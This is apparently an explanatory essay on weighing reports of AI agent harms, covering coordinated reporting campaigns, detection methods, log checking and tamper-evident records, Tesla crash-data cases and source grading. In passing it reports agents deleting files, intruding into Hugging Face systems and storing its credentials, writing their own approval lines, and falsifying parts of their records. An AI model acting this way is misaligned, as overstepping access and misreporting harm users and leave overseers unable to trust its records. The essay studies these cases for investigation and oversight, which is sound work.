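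It also assumes that someone knows *r*. A channel can estimate it only from past cases in which it learned the truth. Researchers have done this for panels of AI models, which a developer might use to sort incoming reports. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on about 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models counted as 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. If a developer asks ten models whether Daniel's screenshot looks genuine and all ten answer yes, those answers probably count as only three or four independent ones.

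### From posts on X to an OECD record

Reports can depend on each other even when no one acts in bad faith. In July 2026, people posted on X about agents that had ignored or deceived them. The Loss of Control Observatory counted more than 300 incidents from those posts. Eastern Eye and other outlets reported the count, and the OECD's monitor then created its own record from that coverage.

The OECD record's AI-generated explanation begins, "The article clearly describes multiple realized harms". The software was judging a newspaper's description of a count of posts reporting incidents. Eastern Eye had said that the project relies on people reporting incidents on X, but the OECD record's summary doesn't mention X.

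That autumn, someone looking for evidence could have found the posts, the Observatory's total, news stories in two languages and a record on an intergovernmental organization's website. The last three were all based on the posts. The Observatory had done some checking by scoring the evidence and merging duplicates, but the news stories and the website record added no evidence about whether the incidents had happened. If a third of the posts were mistaken, every later version would contain the same mistakes.

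The original study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues and the AI Incident Database also include the attack on Shambaugh, but both rely heavily on his blog. To judge how well supported an incident is, a reader should trace each record back to its original witnesses and count them rather than the records.

### Five thousand one-star reviews

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, OpenAI announced a contract with the US Department of War, whose terms its rival Anthropic had refused. Kara Lee of Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app activity, reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026) that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose 775% that day, another 100% on Sunday, and another 480% on Monday, to more than 5,000. Those percentages imply about 50 such reviews on Friday, so the daily number rose about a hundredfold in three days.

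Many of the critical reviews were about the military use of AI, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. These reviews may have been sincere and well informed, but they provide almost no evidence of how ChatGPT behaved. A researcher who counted one-star reviews to detect misbehavior would have seen what looked like a crisis that weekend, even though the product had not changed.

It's unclear how much of the wave was coordinated. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a boycott, and boycotts usually have organizers. But people reacting separately to the same story on the same weekend would also produce a spike. Apple evidently kept accepting reviews, because the number climbed for three days, and Lee doesn't mention Apple removing any. ChatGPT still ranked second in the store.

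Campaigns to get someone's account taken down are less ambiguous. In December 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced that Meta had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. The network had filed hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others. That July, the company had removed a separate Vietnamese group, E47, which mobilized its members to report posts they disliked, according to BusinessWorld.

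A larger case followed in Indonesia. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages that worked together to report people, mainly in the Wahhabi Muslim community, for offenses such as terrorism and hate speech. Some members made fake accounts in real people's names, then used them to report those people for impersonation. They also replaced letters with numbers when they wrote about their targets, to make the posts harder to find. Meta removed the network.

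Gleicher doesn't say how many of the Vietnamese targets lost their accounts, so the success rate of these campaigns is hard to judge. The method would have worked well on ClawHub in February 2026, when four reports were enough to hide a skill.

### Timing, wording, age and targets

A moderator looking for coordination can start with timing. Software divides the day into short intervals, often a minute or two long, and checks whether certain accounts post in the same intervals more often than their general activity would predict. A burst of reports alone is weak evidence of coordination, since a bad update to the agent also produces one.

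Software can also compare the wording of reports. The simplest software looks for identical text, and better software looks for shared words or similar meaning. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, trained a model on 52,863 reviews of 68 games whose average user score was at least four points below the critics' on a ten-point scale. The model was right 88% of the time, missed 27% of the "bombing" reviews and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. If 50 of 1,000 reviews belonged to a bombing, a detector with those error rates would flag about 37 of them, along with 38 ordinary reviews.

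Even those rates depend on a questionable definition. Coronado-Blázquez counted any review of these games with a score of 1 or less as bombing, without evidence that its author had coordinated with anyone. Cyberpunk 2077 was released in 2020 with severe faults, and the users who gave it extremely poor scores were largely right. A model trained on these labels learns the vocabulary of very angry customers, and people whose files an agent has just destroyed would use much of the same vocabulary.

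To measure errors properly, researchers need to know who belongs to a campaign, so *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) used invented campaigns. It combined real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East with posts that a language model wrote for false channels. Most campaigns had ten channels, which posted ordinary news as cover and pushed a fictional story a few times a day.

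The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that the method ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the method compares | AUC against an easy campaign | AUC against a harder one |
|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 when channels post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
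| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy a post | 0.36–0.53 when a model rewords each one |
| Shared words | 0.86–0.93 when a model rewords a story with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 when the story has no such names |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day per channel | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post a day |

An organizer can easily use a language model to reword posts and stagger their timing, which defeats the two simplest ways to detect coordination, checking for similar wording and checking for posts made close together. People can't reliably catch these posts by reading carefully either. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that people recognize AI-written text only 50 to 52% of the time.

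Comparing meanings works much better, even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English, but an AUC of 0.87 is less useful than it sounds. In the quietest campaign, each channel restated a vague rumor in its own style once a day. A moderator who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found none from the campaign. Catching eight of the campaign's ten channels would have meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of the honest channels, about 32 of 195, so four in five flagged channels would have been honest.

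The mistakes were also uneven. The method flagged 29% of channels that collect and relay open-source intelligence, but none of the eight Israeli channels. Honest channels were most likely to be flagged if they repeated the same sources as their neighbors. Members of one user forum who report on agents would probably face the same risk, because they read the same advice and describe problems in the same terms.

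Account age used to be more useful for spotting fake accounts. Most of the 50,000 inauthentic accounts that Meta removed automatically in 2022 were less than two months old. In 2026 the company found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, and it thinks they were probably being stored until they looked old enough to use (Meta, *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, 2026). A rule against reports from new accounts would not stop accounts like these once they had aged, but it would block Helen, who opened her account on the day an agent accused her of forgery.

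Finally, a moderator can check whether the same accounts keep attacking the same targets. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes software that measures, for each product and period, how far the spread of star ratings departs from the usual one, and subtracts the average departure expected by chance. The software then scores each account by adding up the results for the periods in which the account left ratings. An account that rated in periods measuring 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 scores 1.2, while an equally active one whose periods measured 0.4, −0.2 and −0.1 scores 0.1.

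Guo and colleagues tested this by adding manipulated ratings to real Amazon review histories. As they assigned the same ratings to accounts that returned more often, the AUC rose from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.797. The method isn't meant to catch accounts that someone uses only once. It also can't show intent, because an honest customer who happens to rate several products while other people are manipulating those products' ratings will build up a high score too.

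### When honest reporters also use AI

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran their campaigns in a simulation where a language model wrote the honest channels' posts as well. The method that compares meanings had perfectly identified the same reworded campaign among real channels, but in the simulation its AUC fell to about 0.6 because the honest channels already sounded alike. The typical honest channel's score for suspicious similarity was about 40 times higher than in the real data.

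By the autumn of 2026, every report curl received involved AI to some extent, so two strangers who found the same bug may well have submitted similar paragraphs. Channels that collect reports about agents may be heading the same way, and similar wording would then no longer help a developer tell a campaign from a coincidence. In the simulation, campaign channels also posted more cover material, which explains part of the drop.

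Some simulated honest channels read the campaign's story and published their own versions, and the software then flagged several of them as members of the campaign. Someone who reads a false story about an agent, believes it and reports it would look much the same to the software. The report deserves little extra weight, but banning the person as a conspirator would be unfair.

### Who loses when a channel defends itself

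A platform can freeze ratings during a suspicious burst. Metacritic, which collects reviews of games and films, makes users wait 48 hours after a game's release before they can rate it. That gives angry users time to calm down, but it also delays the warnings that early buyers most need. If an update made an agent delete the folders of ten people a day, 20 people would lose theirs during a 48-hour wait. A store could reduce the damage by hiding only the public average and still accepting reviews and passing them to the developer.

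Counting clusters instead of accounts means treating all the reports of one event as one report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues did this to reduce 895 posts to 698 incidents. After grouping posts with similar wording, their software also merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if the texts were similar enough. The researchers warn that this can merge separate incidents by mistake. This is most likely to happen to victims of a common failure who describe it plainly, such as "the agent deleted my files". The 40 customers who shared an opening paragraph could be counted as one complaint. A channel can avoid this by merging reports only when they describe the same loss, at the same time, on the same system.

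Requiring proof of contact with the agent excludes people who have only heard about it. The Observatory's study collected only posts with an image or a link to a chat, and one of the blockchain rating services accepts feedback only after a conversation with the agent. Neither rule would have blocked many of the ChatGPT reviews, since Apple already requires reviewers to have downloaded the app. Requiring a conversation would also exclude Daniel and Helen, who never used the agents that harmed them. For bystanders, a channel could accept proof of the damage instead, such as the drive's history or the email with its technical header.

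Identity checks make a Sybil attack harder, but they also exclude people who will speak only anonymously. They do less against brigading by real people. The Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic accounts and duplicates, so a check would have removed the duplicates and left the real members free to complain. Some platforms give extra weight to judgments that opposing groups agree on, but this requires many people to have seen the same thing. It would not work in Daniel's case, because nobody outside his team saw the folder.

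## Checking a report against logs

The developer's logs might show what the agent did on the Sunday Daniel's folder disappeared, which a count of complaints can't. Software writes the logs while the agent runs, so they don't depend on Daniel's memory or his opinion of the agent. They can still be incomplete or wrong, and they usually belong to a company with an interest in what they show.

### What an investigator needs to see

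Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have documentation of the system and its tools, along with a full activity log. The log contains the developer's standing instructions to the agent, the user's messages, the web pages and files the agent read, the model's written reasoning, and its replies and actions, all timestamped. They also want logs from the software that assembles the model's input and passes its commands to tools.

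An investigator needs all this because the same deletion could have any of several causes. Ruth's messages might include a vague request, such as "clear out the old stuff". The developer's change log might show an update to the agent on Friday. The drive's responses might include an error that the agent misread.

Pustozerova and colleagues add the agent's memory to the list. Many agents save notes from one session to the next. Suppose Ruth's agent read an email in March about dropping some old suppliers, and saved a note that she no longer needs supplier files. A log of Sunday's session alone would show the agent deleting Suppliers for no apparent reason. A record of what the agent wrote to memory, and when it read the note again, would let the investigator trace the deletion back to the email.

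They also want a record of delegation. Ruth's agent may have passed the job to a second agent with the instruction "remove stale folders" and left out her warning about contracts. To find out, an investigator needs the messages between the two agents and the identity each used on the drive.

The list separates what an agent could do from what it did. A product may ask for approval before each deletion by default, but Ruth may have turned that off. An agent may have access to 30 tools and use only two.

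Even a complete log can be hard to read. A browser agent's log may record where on the screen the agent clicked, but not that the button there was labeled "Delete permanently". The log may also use a different time zone from the person making the report. If Daniel is in New York and the folder vanished at 8 p.m. on a Sunday in winter, a log in Coordinated Universal Time will put the deletion at 1 a.m. on Monday, and an engineer who searches only Sunday's entries won't find it.

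### Matching each claim to a record

The developer can check Daniel's four claims separately, though it holds only some of the records.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody or something deleted the folder | A deletion in the drive's history | A move, or a change to Daniel's access |
| This agent did it | A deletion request from the agent in both the drive's records and the developer's | A request from another program, or from Ruth's browser |
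| Nobody authorized it | Ruth's instructions and settings, with no approval that covers Suppliers | An approval from Ruth that lists Suppliers |
| Harm followed | An empty trash folder and no backup | A restored copy |

If a report says an AI agent deleted a folder from an online drive, the drive's history is the best place to start checking, because the company that runs the drive has little stake in whether a person or an agent deleted the folder.

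The agent worked through Ruth's account, so her name beside the deletion doesn't show whether she or the agent made it. But online services often give each connected program its own token, a string that the program sends with every request. If the drive's operator recorded the token, it can distinguish the agent's requests from those made in Ruth's browser. An engineer at the developer can then look for a tool call made at the same second that names the same folder. A match would be strong evidence, because two companies would have recorded the same act separately. If Ruth had connected two agents with one token, the drive's records wouldn't show which one made the deletion, and each agent's developer would have to search its own logs.

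To find out whose authority the agent had, the engineer needs Ruth's messages, the permissions she granted, and any approval. A click in a window that the agent can't operate is good evidence that a person approved. A line of text in the conversation is weaker evidence, because an agent can write one itself, as Claude did in one of the London researchers' cases. No log can show whether Ruth was entitled to approve the loss of contracts that Daniel wrote, because that depends on their company's rules.

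The developer's logs contain almost nothing about harm. Only the drive's operator and Daniel's own team can say whether a copy survives.

### What a reporter can supply

Reporters rarely have the developer's logs, but they can often send stronger evidence than their own account. The table lists types of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
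| Description | What the reporter saw, and when | Anyone can invent or misremember one |
| Screenshot | The words or commands on the screen at one moment | Anyone can edit or crop an image |
| Exported session | The whole session, perhaps with tool calls and times | It is a file that the reporter can edit |
| Share link | A long exchange on the chatbot company's own site | It may omit settings, and it rarely covers work on the user's computer |
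| Third party's record | What reached a mail provider, code host or shared drive | It covers only that service |

Ranking these items by how much they reveal would give a different order. An exported session may contain every command the agent ran, which a share link usually doesn't. The reporter's ability to edit the exported file hardly matters if the developer still has its own copy to compare it with.

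A reporter can make that comparison much easier by including the session's identifier. Ezell and colleagues note that people who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs. The ID alone doesn't prove that the report is true. A plain description that gives the account, folder and time can also help the developer find the logs.

Third parties' records are valuable because neither side wrote them. Helen's email provider had its own record of the message accusing her of forgery, and GitHub recorded what the agent that attacked Shambaugh did on its site. Daniel should therefore request the drive's history from its operator before he asks the developer for anything.

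### Can someone fake a share link?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that share links "cannot be doctored or faked". A user can't rewrite the words on the chatbot company's page, but anyone can build a page that looks similar, so a reader should check the web address.

But an authentic page can still give a false impression. A prankster could save an instruction in his account settings telling the chatbot to confess to secretly deleting his files whenever he asks about them. He could then open a new conversation, ask whether it has touched his files, and share the result. The chatbot did write the confession, but if the shared page leaves out his settings, the confession will look unprompted to readers. Notes that the chatbot saved from earlier conversations could have the same effect.

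A share link is good evidence that the model produced certain text, weaker evidence of why, and poor evidence of anything outside the conversation. A chatbot that writes "I have deleted your files" may not have deleted any. The company can resolve much of this uncertainty by looking up the account's settings and checking whether the model called any tools.

### What the agent says afterwards

If Ruth asks the agent on Monday why it deleted the folder, its answer may be wrong even if it is detailed and apologetic. Software logs events as they happen, but the model writes its answer on Monday, using whatever information it has then. If the software has since condensed Sunday's work into a short summary, the model may have no record of the deletion and may still give a plausible reason for it.

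The wording of the question can also mislead the model. "Why did you delete Suppliers without asking?" assumes that the agent did it, and a model that tends to agree with its user may apologize for a deletion that a synchronization program carried out. Agents also give false accounts of damage they did cause, as some did in Zhong and colleagues' cases.

The reasoning text that the model wrote on Sunday is better evidence, because the software saved it at the time. But as Ezell and colleagues point out, such text doesn't always reflect the process that led to the action. If the model wrote "the user no longer needs this" just before the deletion, the log proves that it wrote those words but not that they explain the deletion. The tool call and the drive's response are the best evidence of what the model did.

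An engineer can still use the agent's later account as a lead. If the agent writes that it ran a command at 9:14, the engineer can check the logs for that command.

### When vehicle data contradicted the drivers

Road safety regulators have checked people's reports against machines' records for years. In December 2019, Brian Sparks petitioned the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to recall Tesla cars, arguing that they sometimes accelerated without the driver's input. He eventually cited 232 complaints from the agency's files, 203 of which reported crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2021), which closed the case, covers 662,109 vehicles.

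The agency added 14 more complaints and examined 217 crashes. For 118 of them, it had Tesla's logs, crash recorder data, video from the car or some combination. In every case of alleged sudden acceleration where it had such data, the evidence indicated that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. In 97% of these crashes, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90%, the driver did not brake, and in the rest, braking began less than a second before impact. About half the crashes happened in the driver's first six months with the car.

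The drivers were probably sincere. People who press the accelerator by mistake believe they are braking, so it seems to them that the car speeds up when they brake. More than 200 people can make that mistake independently, so the large number of similar complaints didn't establish a defect.

NHTSA could check drivers' accounts against more than one record. One driver whose car hit her house said the car had slowed to a stop while she waited for the garage door to open. Tesla's log showed the accelerator going from 0 to 88% in about a second, and video showed that the car never stopped. The crash recorder broadly matched the log but did not capture the driver's late use of the brake. Tesla also confirmed that older software had reversed the sign of the acceleration figures in reports from Model 3 crash recorders, so an investigator relying on one of those reports alone could have thought a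 car gaining speed was slowing down.

A log of the accelerator's position records a sensor's reading, so a sensor fault could look like the driver's mistake. NHTSA therefore reviewed the pedal's design, which has two independent sensors, and the repair history of 204 of the cars. It found no sign of a fault that had contributed to any of the crashes. Someone who checks an agent's logs should similarly ask what produced an entry labeled "user approved", because the label doesn't prove that a user did anything.

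The drivers' descriptions could also be right when their explanations were wrong. In NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), the owner of a parked, empty Model S reported that it drove itself down his driveway three times in half an hour. The log showed that the car was off and its motors were applying no force. The car had moved, as the owner said, but NHTSA concluded that it had most likely slid on fresh snow.

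The agency had no data for 99 of the 217 crashes, or 46%. The data weren't available for 80 of them, and the agency didn't obtain the data for the other 19. If faults in the cars had caused 3% of all the crashes, a random sample of 118 would have had only about a 3% chance of including none of those caused by faults. So faults probably caused very few of the 99 crashes without data either, provided those crashes were similar to the rest. That assumption would fail if the same fault that made a car accelerate also destroyed its data.

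A later petition argued that Tesla's controls make drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA denied that petition too, but a pedal log couldn't have settled the claim, because it records which pedal the driver pressed and not whether the design encouraged the mistake. The same question arises if the log contains Ruth's approval, because she may have clicked "approve" under a list of 60 folders that showed only the first ten.

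### The crash data Tesla couldn't find

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured. The driver had been using Tesla's Autopilot and admitted that his phone had distracted him. In the lawsuit, Benavides v. Tesla, the company said it couldn't find the data the car had recorded about the collision.

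The plaintiffs hired outsiders to recover data from the car's computer, including Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction specialist, and a hacker known as greentheonly. Electrek (2025), a news site that is scathing about Tesla's conduct in the case, draws on the trial transcript to report that they found the car had packed its sensor records into one file, uploaded the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy within about three minutes of the crash. Greentheonly was given a forensic copy of the computer's contents. He found the key data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the file, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025).

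The Spokesman-Review reports that the judge, Beth Bloom, did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the file. She did order Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving the data. The same approach is sensible for cases involving AI agents, because it gives the company that holds the records a reason to search properly without requiring anyone to prove bad faith.

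In 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, and the award came to $242,570,000, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. The judge refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla maintains that its technology had nothing to do with the crash and that the dispute over the data was irrelevant. The recovered file proves that the data existed and that Tesla had received them. The verdict rested on much more than that, so it can't be read as a finding about the file.

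The outsiders succeeded because they had access to the car. The vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card behind the dashboard holds a full set of data. He advised people to let nobody touch the computer after a serious crash and to keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. An agent that runs on Ruth's laptop may leave files that an expert could recover in the same way. If it runs on the developer's servers, she has no equivalent of the memory card and has to trust the developer's search.

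### Two companies' records and one intrusion

In both Tesla cases, individuals made claims against a company. When OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, both sides were technology companies with their own logs, and they still took days to work out what had happened.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion and the first to report it, on July 16. It used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which took hours rather than days. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. The log showed in detail what the intruder had done, but it didn't show who the intruder belonged to.

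OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behavior during one of its tests. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. In its investigation, it had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced the next day that its models were involved.

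The evidence of the agent's identity is about as strong as such evidence gets, because several specific details matched in records that two companies had kept separately, and OpenAI's admission hurt OpenAI itself.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. If a developer tells Daniel it has "no record" of a problem, it may have a record that nobody has connected to his report.

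### Who chooses what the outsiders see

A company that holds the logs can influence the outcome without falsifying anything. It can choose which dates to search, hand over only a sample, or wait until old records expire. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from incidents, and that no outsider checks their analyses.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work there for the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

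OpenAI set the range of dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, and that range excluded the warning signs in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a more complete set, so outsiders who can identify missing data may be able to get it.

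Their review had limits that more goodwill wouldn't have removed. Three people couldn't read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The data was missing some of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record.

METR wants future investigators to have more access, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Governments can demand records that a company might not volunteer. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Alabama's attorney general later sent the company a subpoena, according to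 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Daniel can ask the developer which records its staff searched, for what dates, and whether they looked for the folder, the account or both. He can't send a subpoena or spend six days at its office, but a developer that has done the search can answer these questions in a few lines.

### How long the logs last

Daniel should also ask quickly. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally stored nothing. If Ruth's company had such an agreement, the developer might have no record of the session even on Monday morning.

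The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) require high-risk systems to record logs throughout their lifetime and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Ruth's agent probably isn't high-risk, so the duties may never apply to it.

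The articles also don't require logs to include tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company might keep a log for the full six months and still be unable to tell which agent deleted a folder. Six months may also be too short if the cause came long before the damage. If the misleading note about suppliers dates from March and the deletion from October, the entry that explains the deletion could be gone.

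A sensible compromise is to keep all logs for a short time and keep them longer if a report arrives. Ezell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest keeping logs longer from the start where the stakes are higher, such as when an agent can spend money. This works only if the person who receives the report can stop the deletion in time. If a complaint sits in a support queue for five weeks, a 30-day log will have been deleted before anyone reads the complaint.

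Keeping everything also creates privacy problems. Ruth's session may include her colleagues' salaries, a customer's medical note and the passwords to three accounts. European data protection law generally requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Daniel also isn't the user, so the developer can't simply send him Ruth's conversation.

A log check can answer a narrow question, such as whether any session connected to that drive deleted a folder called Suppliers between Friday and Monday, without revealing anything else. Ruth can then decide whether to show him the rest. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly distinguish what a company should log from what it should disclose. They warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to force confidential information into the resulting report.

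### Making changes visible

A developer could alter its logs, and so could an agent with access to them. The simplest protection against the agent is to store the logs where the agent can't write, but this doesn't reassure an outsider who distrusts the developer.

A tamper-evident log helps with that. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone changes a single word in entry 200, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 201. The developer could recompute every later hash to hide the change, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside organization. A rewritten log would then conflict with the hash held outside. The organization learns nothing about Ruth's files, because it sees only the hash.

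This method can detect changes to existing entries, but not events that the software never recorded or entries that were false from the start. Pustozerova and colleagues consider tamper-resistant storage for the huge volume of data that agents produce to be an open research problem.

Encrypted messaging services have solved a related problem. A platform that can't read its users' messages can't look one up when somebody reports it, and a malicious user could report a message that nobody sent. Facebook introduced a technique called message franking for its encrypted chats in 2016. It works as follows:

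1. The sender's app makes a random key and uses it to compute a code from the message. The key travels inside the encrypted message, and the code travels outside.
2. The platform can't work out the message from the code. It combines the code with the sender, the recipient and the time, and uses a secret key of its own to compute a stamp.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that the message and key produce the same code. If they don't, it rejects the message.
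4. A recipient who wants to report the message sends the platform the message, the key, the code and the stamp. The platform repeats both calculations.

If everything matches, the platform can confirm that this person sent exactly those words at that time, without having stored the message or read it before the report. If the recipient has changed even one word, the code won't match. But franking doesn't supply context, so a recipient can still report an angry reply and leave out the insult that provoked it.

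There doesn't seem to be a widely used equivalent for agent sessions. A developer could build one more easily than Facebook did, because sessions already reach the developer's servers in readable form. After each step, the server could compute a hash of the input, the output, any tool call and the previous hash, then sign it and send the signature to Ruth's software. She would keep the session and the signatures. Anyone could then check that her copy was genuine, even after the developer had deleted its own. This would also suit customers who don't want the developer to store anything.

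Ruth couldn't remove a step from the middle without breaking the chain, although she could leave off the end or withhold the whole session. If the hash also covered her settings, the prankster's trick with the share link would fail. But the signatures would prove only what passed through the developer's servers. If a faulty tool on Ruth's laptop deleted a folder but returned a message saying the folder had been moved, the developer would sign a record that accurately reproduced the false message. Daniel would also still need Ruth to share her copy.

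### When the report and the log disagree

Suppose the developer searches the log properly and finds no sign that its agent deleted Suppliers. The less often the log would miss such a deletion, the more this should lower the developer's confidence in Daniel's claim.

Suppose the developer is 50% confident that the agent made the reported deletion, and the log never shows a deletion that didn't happen. If the log misses 5% of the agent's deletions, finding no record of this one should lower the developer's confidence to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 1.05). If the log misses 40%, perhaps because it leaves out work the agent passed to others, confidence should fall only to about 29% (0.4 ÷ 1.4). The developer can estimate the miss rate by having the agent delete 200 folders on a test drive and counting how many of the deletions appear in the log. This test wouldn't detect an agent that sometimes alters its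 own record.

Sometimes a log entry contradicts the report. If Ruth insists that she approved nothing but the log shows a click on "approve", she has probably forgotten, much as drivers misremember which pedal they pressed. The developer should still do as NHTSA did and look for a separate record, such as one from Ruth's browser, and check that nothing else could have produced the entry.

The report and the log may also both be right. For example, Daniel writes that the agent deleted a folder without permission, meaning his own or the team's, and the log shows that Ruth gave permission. The developer would be wrong to mark his report as false, because the dispute is about whether Ruth was entitled to approve the deletion.

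If the log expired on schedule before anyone complained, it would be missing whether Daniel is right or wrong, so its absence shouldn't change the developer's estimate of whether he is right. His report should then be labeled "unresolved", as should the 99 Tesla crashes without data. If the developer let the log expire after receiving his report, an outsider has some reason to suspect that the contents were unwelcome to the developer, though a slow support queue would also explain the expiry.

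## Weighting reporters of unknown reliability

When no log survives, the developer has Daniel's message and the page from the drive's history, but it doesn't know how often Daniel is right because he has never reported anything before. It still has to decide whether an engineer should spend a morning investigating his complaint.

### Grading the source apart from the information

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War to handle doubtful sources. NATO still uses the code, which rates each source with a letter and each piece of information with a number.

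| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mostly on the source's history, and the number depends mostly on how well the information fits with everything else the grader knows. The grader should choose the two independently.

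Daniel is rated F because his reliability is unknown. F does not rank below E, which is for sources who have let people down before, and an F source may turn out to be excellent. His two claims should get different credibility ratings. With the history page attached, the claim that the files were deleted is a 2 (probably true), and it becomes a 1 (confirmed) if the drive's operator confirms it from its own records. The claim that nobody authorized the deletion stays at 6 (cannot be judged) until somebody asks Ruth.

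People find it hard to grade a source separately from its information. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings were matched pairs such as A1 or C3, and 74% of all ratings were B2. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources send more true reports, but such heavy use of one of 36 possible ratings suggests that the graders gave the ratings little thought. In a later test, officers on an intelligence course departed from the school's answer about 15% of the time on the source and 49% of the time on the information. A flow chart meant to guide them didn't help.

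Samet then tested 37 army captains, and only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. Each captain converted the grades into probabilities fairly consistently, but the captains differed widely, so a "possibly true" from one officer could mislead the next. He suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that takes the source into account. That would be clearer, but if Daniel later turned out to be a liar, nobody could tell how much of the number depended on trusting him. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the reasons along with the probability.

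The wording of the question also affects how people rate a report. When 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated combinations of source reliability and report credibility, they thought a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) was more likely to be accurate than an improbable one from a completely reliable source (A5), but they rated the A5 report more trustworthy. A developer that asks its staff how "trustworthy" a complaint is may therefore get an answer about the sender. It would do better to ask how likely it is that the agent deleted the folder.

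### Anonymous tips in American courts

American judges have spent decades deciding how to weigh sources that the Admiralty code would mark F. In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Susan Gates of selling drugs. According to the letter, Susan would drive their car to Florida on May 3, and Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back with the trunk full of drugs. Investigators confirmed that Lance flew to Florida on May 5, stayed in a room registered in his wife's name, and headed north the next morning with a woman in a car with his license plate. A judge issued a search warrant, and the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

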